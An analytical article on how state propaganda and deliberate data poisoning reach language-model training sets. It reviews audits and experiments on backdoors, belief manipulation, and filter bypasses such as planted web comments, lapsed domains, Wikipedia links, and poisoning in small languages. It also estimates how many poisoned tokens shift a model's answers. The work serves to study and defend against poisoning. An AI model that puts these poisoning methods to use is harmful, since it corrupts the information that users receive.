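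One article DFRLab tested was a January 2023 RT piece promoting the Kremlin's false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year, and Llama completed it almost word for word.

Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation known for imitating the websites of Western newspapers, did worse in DFRLab's completion test. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites, Reliable Russian News, during 2023, but Llama didn't reproduce any of the material DFRLab tried. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or each article may have appeared too rarely for the model to memorise it. DFRLab concludes that Doppelgänger "has made little progress in compromising LLMs", but a failed completion test isn't enough to show that.

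In another case, the design of the websites kept the propaganda out of Common Crawl's archive. Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other labels. Their web pages are almost empty until a script loads the article, and Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts. DFRLab opened several of the archived pages and found no article text. Llama also could not complete the articles.

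The same firms also host paid press releases, which don't depend on a script. One advertised a documentary about the Iraq War by CGTN, China's international state broadcaster, and came out just before President Biden's summit on democracy in March 2023. Llama reproduced it almost word for word. Llama also gave the correct phone numbers and web addresses of companies that had advertised through these sites, which suggests that Meta's quality filters let through a good deal of advertising.

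Pravda itself remains untested. Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, when the English site was six months old, and Common Crawl still had hardly any of its articles eleven months later. If Llama failed to complete a Pravda article from 2025, that would not show whether Pravda's pages get through developers' filters, because the article did not exist when Meta collected the data. A proper test needs a base model that is large enough to memorise articles and was trained on web text from 2025. DFRLab chose Llama because developers rarely release base models of that size.

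The training data of at least one major model contains state propaganda, and DFRLab announced its results by saying that training data "has already been compromised". The propaganda it found there was an article on RT's own website and a press release promoting a programme on Chinese state television, both written for people. The audit shows that material that may have been produced for machines has reached the archive, but not that it has reached a model's training data.

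### Propaganda on other people's pages

A developer can start filtering Pravda out of a training set by excluding its web addresses, although new ones keep appearing. Excluding addresses doesn't work when the propaganda is on a website that the developer wants to include.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, a 2023 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, showed two ways an attacker could change what goes into training sets. Some training sets are lists of web addresses from which each developer has to download the pages or pictures again. If the owner of a listed site lets its registration lapse, somebody else can buy the address and change what later developers receive. An attacker could also edit Wikipedia, which nearly every developer uses.

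Links to Pravda have appeared on Wikipedia. In December 2023 a user of the French edition added two Pravda articles as sources to a page about a military operation in the Red Sea, one day after the page was created. Re: Russia, a website that analyses Russian politics, reports that DFRLab and CheckFirst later found 1,907 such links on 1,672 pages in 44 languages. Russian pages had 922 of them, Ukrainian pages 580 and English pages 133. A link can lend support to a sentence on a Wikipedia page, and that sentence enters the training set with the page unless another editor removes it, although the link doesn't bring in the Pravda article itself. Some of these links were probably deliberate, while others may come from editors who found a Pravda page through a search engine and didn't know what it was.

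Wikipedia is also a small target. It accounts for only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, the openly published training set. Graf and colleagues therefore looked at comment sections on ordinary web pages. Their estimate of about 0.13 per cent multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is captured) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

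Graf and colleagues obtained the first probability by scanning 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl release for traces of comment-section software. The result probably overstates the exposure, because a page can display comments without letting a stranger add one. In a larger count of pages with comment software, fewer than a quarter accepted comments from people without an account. If only those pages were exposed, the final estimate would fall to about 0.03 per cent. Moderators and spam filters would reduce it further, by an amount the simulation couldn't measure.

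The second probability depends on the program that extracts the plain text, which is meant to keep the article and drop menus, buttons and other clutter. Graf and colleagues replaced genuine comments in their saved copies of the pages with planted ones averaging 38 words, then counted how many survived the program that the developers of Dolma 3 had used. A program that discarded comments would bring this probability, and therefore the whole product, close to zero.

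The last probability, 0.055, is the product of the pass rates for three sets of filters. Rules about length, repetition, odd symbols and blocked addresses let through 28.8 per cent of the pages. A language filter then kept the 40.4 per cent of the remaining pages that were in English. A program that rates text quality accepted 47.1 per cent of those. Removing duplicates made no further difference.

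Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than pages with planted comments. The filters evaluate each page as a whole, so a good recipe helps a false comment beneath it pass, an advantage that a propagandist's own website lacks.

The result is a share of all pages in the crawl, most of which have no comments. Among pages that do have them, about 4 per cent would carry a planted comment into the training set. The result also counts pages rather than words, and a 38-word comment is much shorter than an encyclopedia article. It assumes that somebody managed to comment on every page that has a comment section, so it measures how exposed the data is. Graf and colleagues do not report finding any real campaign of this kind.

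Some developers now use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether this removes planted text by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase pages containing several kinds of poison. Strings of random characters survived in about 1 per cent of the pages, and an odd phrase meant to serve as a trigger survived in 6.7 per cent. Plain claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 per cent. Rewriting is much better at removing the random strings and trigger phrases used in backdoors than at removing propaganda, because a good paraphrase preserves what a text asserts.

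### Why advertisements fail

Anyone can buy advertising, and it appears on far more pages than comments do. But Graf and colleagues examined a million or more advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found that nearly 93 per cent were empty. An advertising network normally auctions the space while the page loads in a browser, and a script then inserts the winning advertisement. Common Crawl does not run the script, so it never receives the advertisement. The articles on Glassbridge's pages are missing from the archive for the same reason.

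Some other crawlers do run scripts, so Graf and colleagues loaded 10,000 of the pages again with one that behaves like a full browser. Most of the slots now filled, but three quarters of them held the advertisement in a separate frame, which browsers isolate from the rest of the page for security, so the page's text still did not include it. About 6 per cent of the slots did add words to the page, but none came from an advertiser. They were either topics that Google suggests when it has no advertisement to show or stray pieces of code. The probability of capture is therefore practically zero, and so is the product, however many pages carry advertisements. This applies only to automated advertising. An article that a company pays a newspaper to publish is ordinary text to a crawler, as the Chinese press releases were.

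### Smaller languages

All of these numbers come from filters designed for English. The language filter removed six in ten of the pages that reached it, and many of those may have been good pages in Spanish or Turkish. If a developer kept every language and the other filters worked equally well on all of them, the estimate for comments would rise from 0.13 to about 0.33 per cent, or one page in 300. The true figure could be higher or lower, because programs that rate the quality of English prose may not work well on other languages.

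The amount of competing text matters even more. Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker can more easily saturate the web in a language that has little text online. Pravda publishes in Irish and Basque as well as in English. Forty thousand pages are a negligible share of the English text in Common Crawl, but the same number in Irish would be a noticeable share of what a developer could find. Many developers working in such languages have no large archive of reliable journalism to offset the propaganda. Neither DFRLab nor Graf and colleagues have measured how much propaganda the training data for any of these languages contains.

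## How much planted text does it take to change what a model says?

Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every model they trained, regardless of how much clean text was in the training data. This is the best-known number in research on data poisoning, but it doesn't measure what a propaganda network could achieve, because the backdoor only made a model produce gibberish after a nonsense phrase. A propagandist wants to change a model's answers to ordinary questions about a war or a border, which is called belief manipulation. Researchers have run fewer experiments on this, mostly with small models, and no single number sums up the results.

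### The backdoor experiments

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a computing budget. The largest model was therefore trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice the usual amount of text. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training set and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 training runs.

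The poisoned documents began as ordinary prose and turned into random tokens after the trigger. Souly and colleagues tested the backdoor by comparing the perplexity of a model's output with and without the trigger in its prompt. A perplexity of 50 means each token was, on average, about as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely options. They regarded a rise of 50 as noticeable damage. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the backdoor did not work with 100.

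The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The largest model was not much harder to poison than the smallest, so the share of poisoned text did not decide the outcome. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the smaller share.

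They also planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. But when they kept training the model on clean text for at least another 1,700 steps, the trigger gradually worked less often. Poisoned text early in training may therefore have less effect than poisoned text near the end.

Clean text doesn't always weaken a backdoor, though. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used 5,000 lists of numbers that Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open-weight model, had written for a user called Michael while under instructions to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned (trained further) on them never answered in German. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 100,000 more lists added, which the model had written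 for other users without the German instruction, it answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

The proposed explanation is that the poisoned lists alone give the model no way to tell whether the German goes with the name or with the task. The clean lists show the same task without the German, so the model can link the German to the name. The same poisoned lists had no effect when they made up all of the data, but a large effect when they made up 5 per cent. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. Fine-tuning on lists of numbers is very different from pretraining on the web, but the experiment shows how misleading a percentage can be.

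In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that backdoors planted in pretraining can also survive clean post-training and remain active in agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer).

### Why a nonsense phrase is a special case

During training, a model learns which text tends to follow which. Only the planted documents contain the trigger, so gibberish always follows it in the training data. A training set ten times larger would have ten times as many news reports, recipes and forum posts, but none would contain the trigger followed by a sensible sentence.

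A political claim usually has competition. Let f be the number of documents that support the false answer and t the number that support a different one. The share that seems to matter is then

s = f / (f + t)

A nonsense trigger appears only in planted documents, so they make up 100 per cent of the documents containing it, whether the training set has a billion tokens or a trillion. For a political claim, the number of other documents on the subject normally grows with the training set, so 250 planted ones make up a smaller and smaller share. If a million pages report that Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, 250 denials make up 0.025 per cent of the pages on the question. But if only three pages mention the supposed vote in Tolvane, all saying it never happened, 250 false ones make up 99 per cent.

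This is a rough guide, and nobody has tested whether it holds generally. It gives equal weight to a careful local history and a copied Telegram post. It also leaves out indirect evidence, such as a page about the border in 1991 that makes a vote look unlikely without mentioning the village.

A propagandist also has a harder task than someone planting a backdoor, which adds a response to a prompt that nobody else uses. Belief manipulation has to replace the model's existing answer, however people phrase the question.

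### Experiments with beliefs

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to track poisoned text from pretraining through post-training, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of which were poisoned. Three of their four attacks were backdoors. The fourth had no trigger and used invented conversations in which an assistant always preferred one product to another, such as HP printers to Epson's, or got a factual comparison wrong, such as calling the Yangtze longer than the Nile. After post-training, the models still leaned towards the planted answers. The only attack that did not survive was a backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests.

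Zhang and colleagues also reported that poisoning 0.001 per cent of the data could be enough. Because pretraining is expensive, they tested this rate only with their strongest attack, a gibberish backdoor. They tested attempts to change a model's beliefs only at 0.1 per cent. In a commercial-scale training set of 15 trillion tokens, that would be 15 billion tokens, or 30 million articles of 500 tokens each. The Pravda network would need more than eight years to publish that many at the rate NewsGuard reported, 3.6 million articles a year.

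They considered 0.1 per cent realistic because Wikipedia supplied 4.3 per cent of the training data they looked at and, by an earlier estimate, an attacker could alter 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia. Together, these figures imply that an attacker could alter nearly 0.3 per cent of the training data. But Wikipedia is a much smaller share of Dolma 3, where the same edits would affect only about 0.004 per cent of documents.

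Graf and colleagues tested the effect of much less poison on models' beliefs. Their experiment with Boeing and Airbus was one of a set that also paired Citroën with Renault and Pfizer with Moderna. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with poison making up 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 per cent of the tokens. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers favouring one company, planted 40 and kept 20 for testing. A model's score was how often it gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped.

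In the largest base model, a 0.001 per cent share of planted text moved the score by 11.2 percentage points, and a 0.1 per cent share moved it by 19.0. After post-training on chat and safety examples, the shifts were only 2.3 and 2.6 points. Planting a hundred times as much text therefore added only 0.3 points in the finished chatbot, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few test questions.

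Post-training removed more of the effect from larger models. At the 0.1 per cent share, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of its shift and the largest about 14 per cent. Even if this trend continues up to commercial models, size alone may not protect them, because Zhang and colleagues still found a consistent bias in larger models after two kinds of post-training.

The format of the poison also mattered. Most of the planted texts carried labels such as "User" and "Assistant", which real propaganda rarely does. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels, the largest base model still shifted by 18.2 points, but after post-training it scored slightly below a clean model. Post-training teaches a model to answer in conversations, so poison formatted as a conversation may carry over more easily. A news article would be closer to the unlabelled version.

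### Does the share matter, or the number of documents?

Graf and colleagues sorted their results by the share of training data that was poisoned. They trained their models on about 40 tokens per parameter, so we can also work out how many poisoned tokens were in each model's training data.

| Model size | Share of poison | Poisoned tokens (approx.) | Shift in base model (points) | Shift after post-training (points) |
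|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 |

In the base models, similar numbers of poisoned tokens had similar effects, even when their share of the training data differed tenfold. About 270,000 poisoned tokens moved a model by roughly 10 points, and about 2.7 million moved it by roughly 18, whether the model had 65 million parameters or 709 million. Adding more had little further effect. This suggests that the effect on a model's beliefs depends on the absolute number of poisoned tokens, much as it does for backdoors.

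But little other training text addressed these beliefs. Few web pages discuss whether Boeing offers better after-sales support than Airbus, and the clean models chose each company about half the time, so the poison only had to shift models that favored neither. Without poisoning, a model would choose a claim that contradicts most of its training data much less often, and Graf and colleagues didn't test such a claim.

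The planted text was also unusually repetitive. Forty short texts had to make up the full amount, so each model must have trained on them many times. Developers who remove duplicates would catch most of the repeats, and a real campaign would need more varied text to have the same effect.

### When the model has also read the truth

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested falsehoods that contradict established facts, such as the claim that tigers are the fastest animals. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 facts, written in styles such as news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia entries. Some texts stated the truth and others a plausible falsehood. When a tenth of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer to 5 to 9 per cent of questions. When half were false, the figure was still only 27 to 33 per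 cent, presumably because the original pretraining had already taught the models the truth. It exceeded 55 per cent only when at least nine in ten texts were false.

These shares aren't comparable with the 0.1 per cent in the pretraining experiments, because this corpus contained only statements about the disputed facts. A false share of 10 per cent here corresponds to s in the formula above. The experiment is the best available evidence that competing text protects a model, but it can't show whether share or count matters more, because Churina and colleagues varied both at once.

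They measured belief as a difference in log-likelihood:

ΔLL = log p(true answer) − log p(false answer)

A positive value means the model favours the truth, and a belief flips when the value falls below zero. Preferences tended to stay stable for a long stretch of training, then change quickly. With entirely false text, the change became visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps.

Some of this abruptness may come from recording only which answer the model favours. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false statements about capital cities and looked at the cases where a small model still favoured the correct city. In those cases, the correct city's average lead over the false one had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 on a logarithmic scale. An auditor who checked only the model's answers would have passed it on those facts, although a little more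 false training text would probably have changed the answers.

Adding more documents about the same falsehood eventually makes little difference. In an experiment from *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), Qwen3-8B learned 40 false facts. Its belief rate rose from 8 per cent with one document per fact to 28 per cent with 100, but only to 32 per cent with 500.

Tian and Rizoiu also tested real misinformation from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, when Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu continued training a model on a small set of texts that included 100 passages from such posts. They then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning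 arson. In 15 of 36 answers, the model claimed there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts.

Only seven of those 15 answers gave the figure of 183 arrests. Others gave 133, 18 or 13. The model reproduced the story more reliably than the number, so a search for that number would have missed more than half of the false answers.

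The same study offers some direct evidence that only text on the same subject competes with a falsehood. In one experiment with capital cities, a model began its answer with the false city on 121 of 165 prompts. After further training on text that left out those countries, the count rose to 146. Training on true statements about the countries brought back the correct answers, but the repair was incomplete. In one set of runs, the corrected models favoured the right capital almost every time in direct questions, but did no better than chance in a guessing game that relied on their yes-or-no answers about capitals.

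### Forty thousand articles in a large training set

The roughly 40,000 Pravda pages that DFRLab counted in Common Crawl make a useful worked example. Assume that each article has 500 tokens, that all of them get through the developer's filters, and that they go into a training set of 15 trillion tokens. The second assumption is very generous to the propagandist. The calculation is

40,000 × 500 = 20 million tokens

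20 million / 15 trillion ≈ 0.0000013, or 0.00013 per cent

This share, 0.00013 per cent, is close to the 0.00016 per cent that was enough to plant a backdoor in the 13-billion-parameter model, and it comes from 160 times as many documents. Applied directly, the backdoor result would imply that Pravda had already succeeded. But the share is also less than a seventh of the smallest that Graf and colleagues tested for beliefs, which, taken alone, would imply that the effect must be tiny.

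Neither conclusion is sound, because the articles don't all make the same claim. Suppose that one in 200 repeats a particular false story. That leaves 200 articles totalling 100,000 tokens. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, that amount moved base models by between three and ten points on questions with little competition. If 5,000 accurate pages cover the same story, the false articles make up about 4 per cent of the text on the subject, well below the 10 per cent at which Churina and colleagues got false answers 5 to 9 per cent of the time.

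These comparisons mix small models with large ones and pretraining with continued pretraining, so they can only indicate an order of magnitude. Still, they suggest that a network of Pravda's size probably could not change a large model's answers about a well-covered subject through training alone. But for a subject like Tolvane, about which only three accurate pages exist, the same 200 articles would be nearly all of the model's training text.

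### Obscure claims and small languages

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, give a mathematical reason to worry about subjects with little clean text. They didn't study beliefs. They asked how much worse a model gets at predicting clean text as the share of poison grows. In models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the damage roughly followed this formula:

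Δ ≈ C · ε^a

Here ε is the share of poisoned tokens, and Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. A Δ of 0.02 means that perplexity is 2 per cent higher than in an identical model trained without poison. C sets the overall size of the damage, and the exponent a sets how quickly it grows with ε. Cutting the poison to a tenth cuts the damage to a hundredth if a is 2, to a tenth if a is 1, and to just under a third if a is 0.5.

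The simplest theory predicts that the exponent a is 2. Training on clean text brings a model's parameters to a point where its error is at a minimum. A little poison moves them away from that point by a distance proportional to ε, and near a smooth minimum the error grows with the square of the distance. But the exponents that Halder and colleagues measured weren't whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training length.

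A smooth valley provably allows only whole-number exponents. Fractional exponents may come from rare examples that carry a lot of information. A learner that limits the influence of extreme examples loses some of that information, but giving them full weight also lets in more poison. The best compromise depends on how much poison there is, which produces a fractional exponent.

In the simplified model that Halder and colleagues solved exactly, the exponent a depends on how much clean data is available. When clean data is plentiful, it dilutes the poison on everything the model learns. When it is scarce, most of what the model learns is unaffected by the poison, but a poisoned example can outweigh the few clean ones on whatever it does affect. In one case they solved, a was 1 with plentiful data and 0.5 with scarce data, so cutting the share of poison to a hundredth would cut the damage to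 a hundredth with plentiful data, but only to a tenth with scarce data.

The experiments used random characters and sudden switches to French as poison. Applying the solvable model to real language models requires assumptions that haven't been confirmed yet. The theory can't predict how many articles would change an answer about Ukraine, but it suggests that filtering out most of the propaganda would help less where clean text is scarce.

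Churina and colleagues found that models shifted more on well-known, concrete facts than on specialised ones, which seems to contradict the idea that obscure claims are easier to plant. But they trained their models on the same proportions of true and false statements for every fact. This removed a disadvantage that obscure facts have on the web, where there are far fewer true statements about them to counter false ones.

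The same articles can make up a much larger share of the training text in a small language. Suppose a developer has collected one billion tokens in such a language, including all 40,000 articles. The articles' 20 million tokens are 2 per cent of that text, which is 15,000 times their share of the large training set and 20 times the highest share that Graf and colleagues tested. If the developer adds the language through continued pretraining, the model also trains on the propaganda late, with less clean text afterwards to weaken its effect.

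What a model has learned in English may offer some protection in other languages. When Churina and colleagues poisoned models in English and questioned them in Russian, correct answers became less common, as they had in English, but the models gave ambiguous answers more often and the planted falsehood less often than they did in English. Knowledge evidently transfers only partly between languages, so accurate reporting in English probably helps someone who asks in Irish less than someone who asks in English. None of these experiments poisoned a training set in a small language, and the developers who most need to know how much planted text that would take are among those least able to pay for repeated training runs.

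## Do state-controlled media shape models without any attack?

State-controlled media almost certainly shape models, at least in Chinese. In six linked studies, Waight and colleagues found text scripted by the Chinese state in a public training set, got commercial models to reproduce some of it, and made an open-weight model more favourable to the Chinese government by training it on more of it. They also found that commercial models give answers more favourable to Beijing when the question is in Chinese, and that a similar pattern appears in other countries with little press freedom. The last two findings are harder to interpret, because factors other than state media could also explain them.

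### Scripted news on ordinary websites

Chinese newspapers regularly print articles that the central authorities have written for them. Waight and colleagues took 530,694 articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to such scripts and added 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched for the same wording in the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a training set derived from Common Crawl.

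The search compared sequences of five words and scored each pair of documents from 0, for no sequences in common, to 1, for identical sequences. Waight and colleagues counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match, because one research assistant judged that 86 per cent of the pairs just above that level involved copying, from each other or from a shared source, and another judged that 95 per cent did. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched. Among documents naming political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent. Documents about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate.

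Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, compared with 7.6 per cent of all the Chinese documents. The ten websites with the most matches included a biotechnology company's, a machinery manufacturer's and one for reading novels. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, says in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that official phrasing moves through newspapers, apps and reposts until "it looks like part of the broader information environment". A developer who excluded every state outlet's web address would probably have kept most of this text.

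Most of the matching documents share only some passages with a scripted propaganda article, and the shared words may be stock official language. A company's notice about a party congress could therefore count as a match without being a propaganda article.

The matching documents outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia's own site by 41 to 1, but this compares copies found anywhere on the web with originals on a single site. When Waight and colleagues searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way they had searched for the state's, the ratio fell to 12 to 1. That is still a large difference, since the two collections they searched for were of similar size.

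### What commercial models can recite

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data secret, so Waight and colleagues used a completion test, as DFRLab did with Llama. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state texts and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages, and gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each. The models produced near copies of the rest for between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state phrases. They did at least as well on these as on the ordinary phrases.

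Official Chinese is full of formulas, so the models might have predicted the endings without having memorised the phrases. To check, the researchers counted how often different endings followed each opening in a sample of CulturaX. Only one ending followed the opening for 44 per cent of the ordinary phrases, compared with 6 per cent of the state phrases. The state phrases were therefore harder to predict, so memorisation is the better explanation.

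The researchers also tested three-sentence passages from each of 6,499 articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. The five models reproduced 37 different passages between them. One was Xi's message of condolence to Vladimir Putin after an airliner fire in Moscow, and another announced a cut in interest rates. These passages are mundane and presumably accurate, but they are good evidence that whole state-scripted articles were in the training data. The completion rates don't measure how much of the data came from such articles, because the researchers deliberately chose phrases that a model was likely to have memorised.

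### Training a model on the scripts

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by continuing to pretrain Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news and a second on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. They trained a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. All three then received the same short post-training in English. GPT-4o judged whether their answers to 144 questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

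After 6,400 training examples of up to 512 tokens each (at most 3.3 million tokens in total), the copy trained on scripted news gave the more favourable answer almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two copies' answers also became more favourable, but Waight and colleagues consistently found that scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state-controlled news and then general Chinese text.

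When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on ordinary web pages answered yes. The one trained on unscripted news called the political system a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news described China as a democratic country.

The comparison with unscripted news is the most valuable part of the experiment because it helps isolate the effect of the scripts themselves. Both sets of articles were in Chinese, came from state-controlled newspapers and covered broadly similar subjects, so language and topic can't easily explain why the scripted articles made the model friendlier than the unscripted ones did.

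A commercial model would probably shift less. Llama 2 was trained on little other Chinese text, and the scripts came at the end of its pretraining, when new text tends to have more influence. The effect also shrank when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, and commercial developers do far more post-training than the researchers did. A second run with Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results, so the effect isn't peculiar to Llama 2.

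Training on scripted news also affected answers in other languages. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean, and it was weaker in English. Traditional Chinese also shares the most tokens with the simplified Chinese of the training texts, followed by Japanese and then Korean. If commercial models learned from the same kind of material, their answers about China should be more favorable in Chinese than in English.

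### The same question in two languages

Waight and colleagues tested this prediction on GPT-3.5 in November 2023. They asked about political leaders, institutions and systems in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language of each. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time when the question was about China, and 52.8 per cent of the time, close to chance, when it was about another country.

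A larger test in 2024 used language models as judges, which is cheaper but less trustworthy. The researchers checked the judges against human ratings, and correcting for the judges' errors made little difference.

| Model | Chinese-prompted answer about China judged more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |

The gap was wider for each company's more capable model, but still smaller than the gap between companies. China's DeepSeek-R1 gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99 per cent of the questions.

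Real users might not ask the same questions as researchers, so Waight and colleagues repeated the test with 822 prompts mentioning Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models again favoured China more in Chinese. Half of the Chinese political requests in a WildChat sample were for help writing text, such as a school essay or work document, so a slanted answer may reach readers who never used a chatbot.

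### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state-controlled media shape models elsewhere too, answers in a country's own language should be more favourable to its government where the press is less free. This is hard to test in Spanish or Arabic because many governments' media use those languages. So Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their national language. In early 2025, they asked four GPT and Claude models 4,941 questions about these countries in their national languages, and compared the answers with those to the same questions in English.

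The national language produced the more favourable answer more often in countries with less press freedom. In the countries with the freest press, Claude's answers were about equally favourable in both languages, while the GPT models' answers tended to be less favourable in the national language. Waight and colleagues note that competing news outlets may produce more negative coverage. Critical journalism in countries with a free press, rather than propaganda elsewhere, may therefore explain part of the difference between countries.

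The pattern largely held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language, or used other measures of press freedom. It did not appear when they asked about the United States and China in the same national languages, so these languages don't simply make a model's answers more positive about every government.

### Other reasons for a friendlier answer

The comparison between countries is still a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. They are often poorer, and models may work less well in their languages. Language can't be the whole explanation, because the freer countries in the sample include Iceland and Estonia, whose languages also have few speakers.

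Post-training could also matter. If developers train a model mainly in English to give balanced answers on politics, its answers may be less balanced in Uzbek. A model might also infer from a question in Vietnamese that the user is Vietnamese, and be more tactful about Vietnam's leaders. Researchers could test this by asking in English and telling the model that the user lives in Hanoi.

The effects of censorship are hard to separate from those of propaganda, since the same governments usually practise both. A model could give friendlier answers because its training data included praise or because the data lacked criticism that censors had removed. Training on ordinary Chinese web pages also made Llama 2's answers somewhat friendlier to the government, even though the researchers had removed pages that resembled the state texts. The remaining pages may reflect censorship, sincere approval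 of the government, or opinions that state media helped to form. The cause matters because developers can delete propaganda from a training set but can't add articles that censorship kept from being published.

Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. This is convincing for China, because they found text from state-controlled media in training data and showed by experiment that it can shift a model's output. For the other countries they have only the correlation, which makes the same explanation likely but leaves the size of the effect unknown.

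All of these tests also measure tone. The more favourable of two answers can still be critical, and a favourable answer need not be false. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, tells readers to "expect your chatbot to parrot propaganda". The audits don't support that as a general expectation, because they didn't count how many answers repeated a false claim.

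### Do newer models do the same?

The main audits used models from 2023 and 2024, which are now badly out of date. Waight and colleagues have since repeated three of the studies on newer models: the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese with English, and the comparison between countries. They publish these replications on a companion website.

Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports a repeat of the cross-country audit with GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest model, in 38 countries. Answers in the national language again favoured those in power more often where the media were less open, so the pattern has lasted through several generations of models. But the repeat used the original design, so it can't show whether state media, post-training or something else is responsible.

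The difference between a model's answers in different languages may also disappear while the influence remains. Waight and colleagues point out that a developer could translate every question into English before the model answers it. Users would then get the same answer in every language, with whatever slant the model had in English.

### Influence that nobody planned

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a lot, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has little other text and is spoken mainly in one country. When a ministry makes thirty newspapers print the same article to control what its own citizens read, it also happens to produce the repetition that someone deliberately poisoning training data would have to arrange.

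Institutions with no interest in propaganda can have the same effect. Waight and colleagues also studied official vaccination schedules from about 60 countries and concluded that public health authorities influence models. Few people would object to a model repeating the Finnish health ministry's advice in Finnish. State media are more worrying because they often have a reason to mislead.

### When independent publishers block crawlers

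Li and colleagues searched two public training sets, FineWeb and FineWeb-2, for the web addresses of state media outlets. The resulting collection, WorldStateMedia, has 118 million articles from outlets in 136 countries, but only 58 million are different articles because Common Crawl collected many pages more than once. They count public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, as well as Russia's RT. They divided the outlets into editorially independent and controlled ones using labels from State Media Monitor, a database that assesses funding, ownership and editorial control.

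In 2013, controlled outlets supplied 39 per cent of the state media pages in English. By mid-2025 they supplied 93 per cent. This looks like a flood of propaganda, but state media were never more than about 0.6 per cent of all English pages, and their total share fell over the period. Multiplying the two sets of figures shows what changed:

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
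| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

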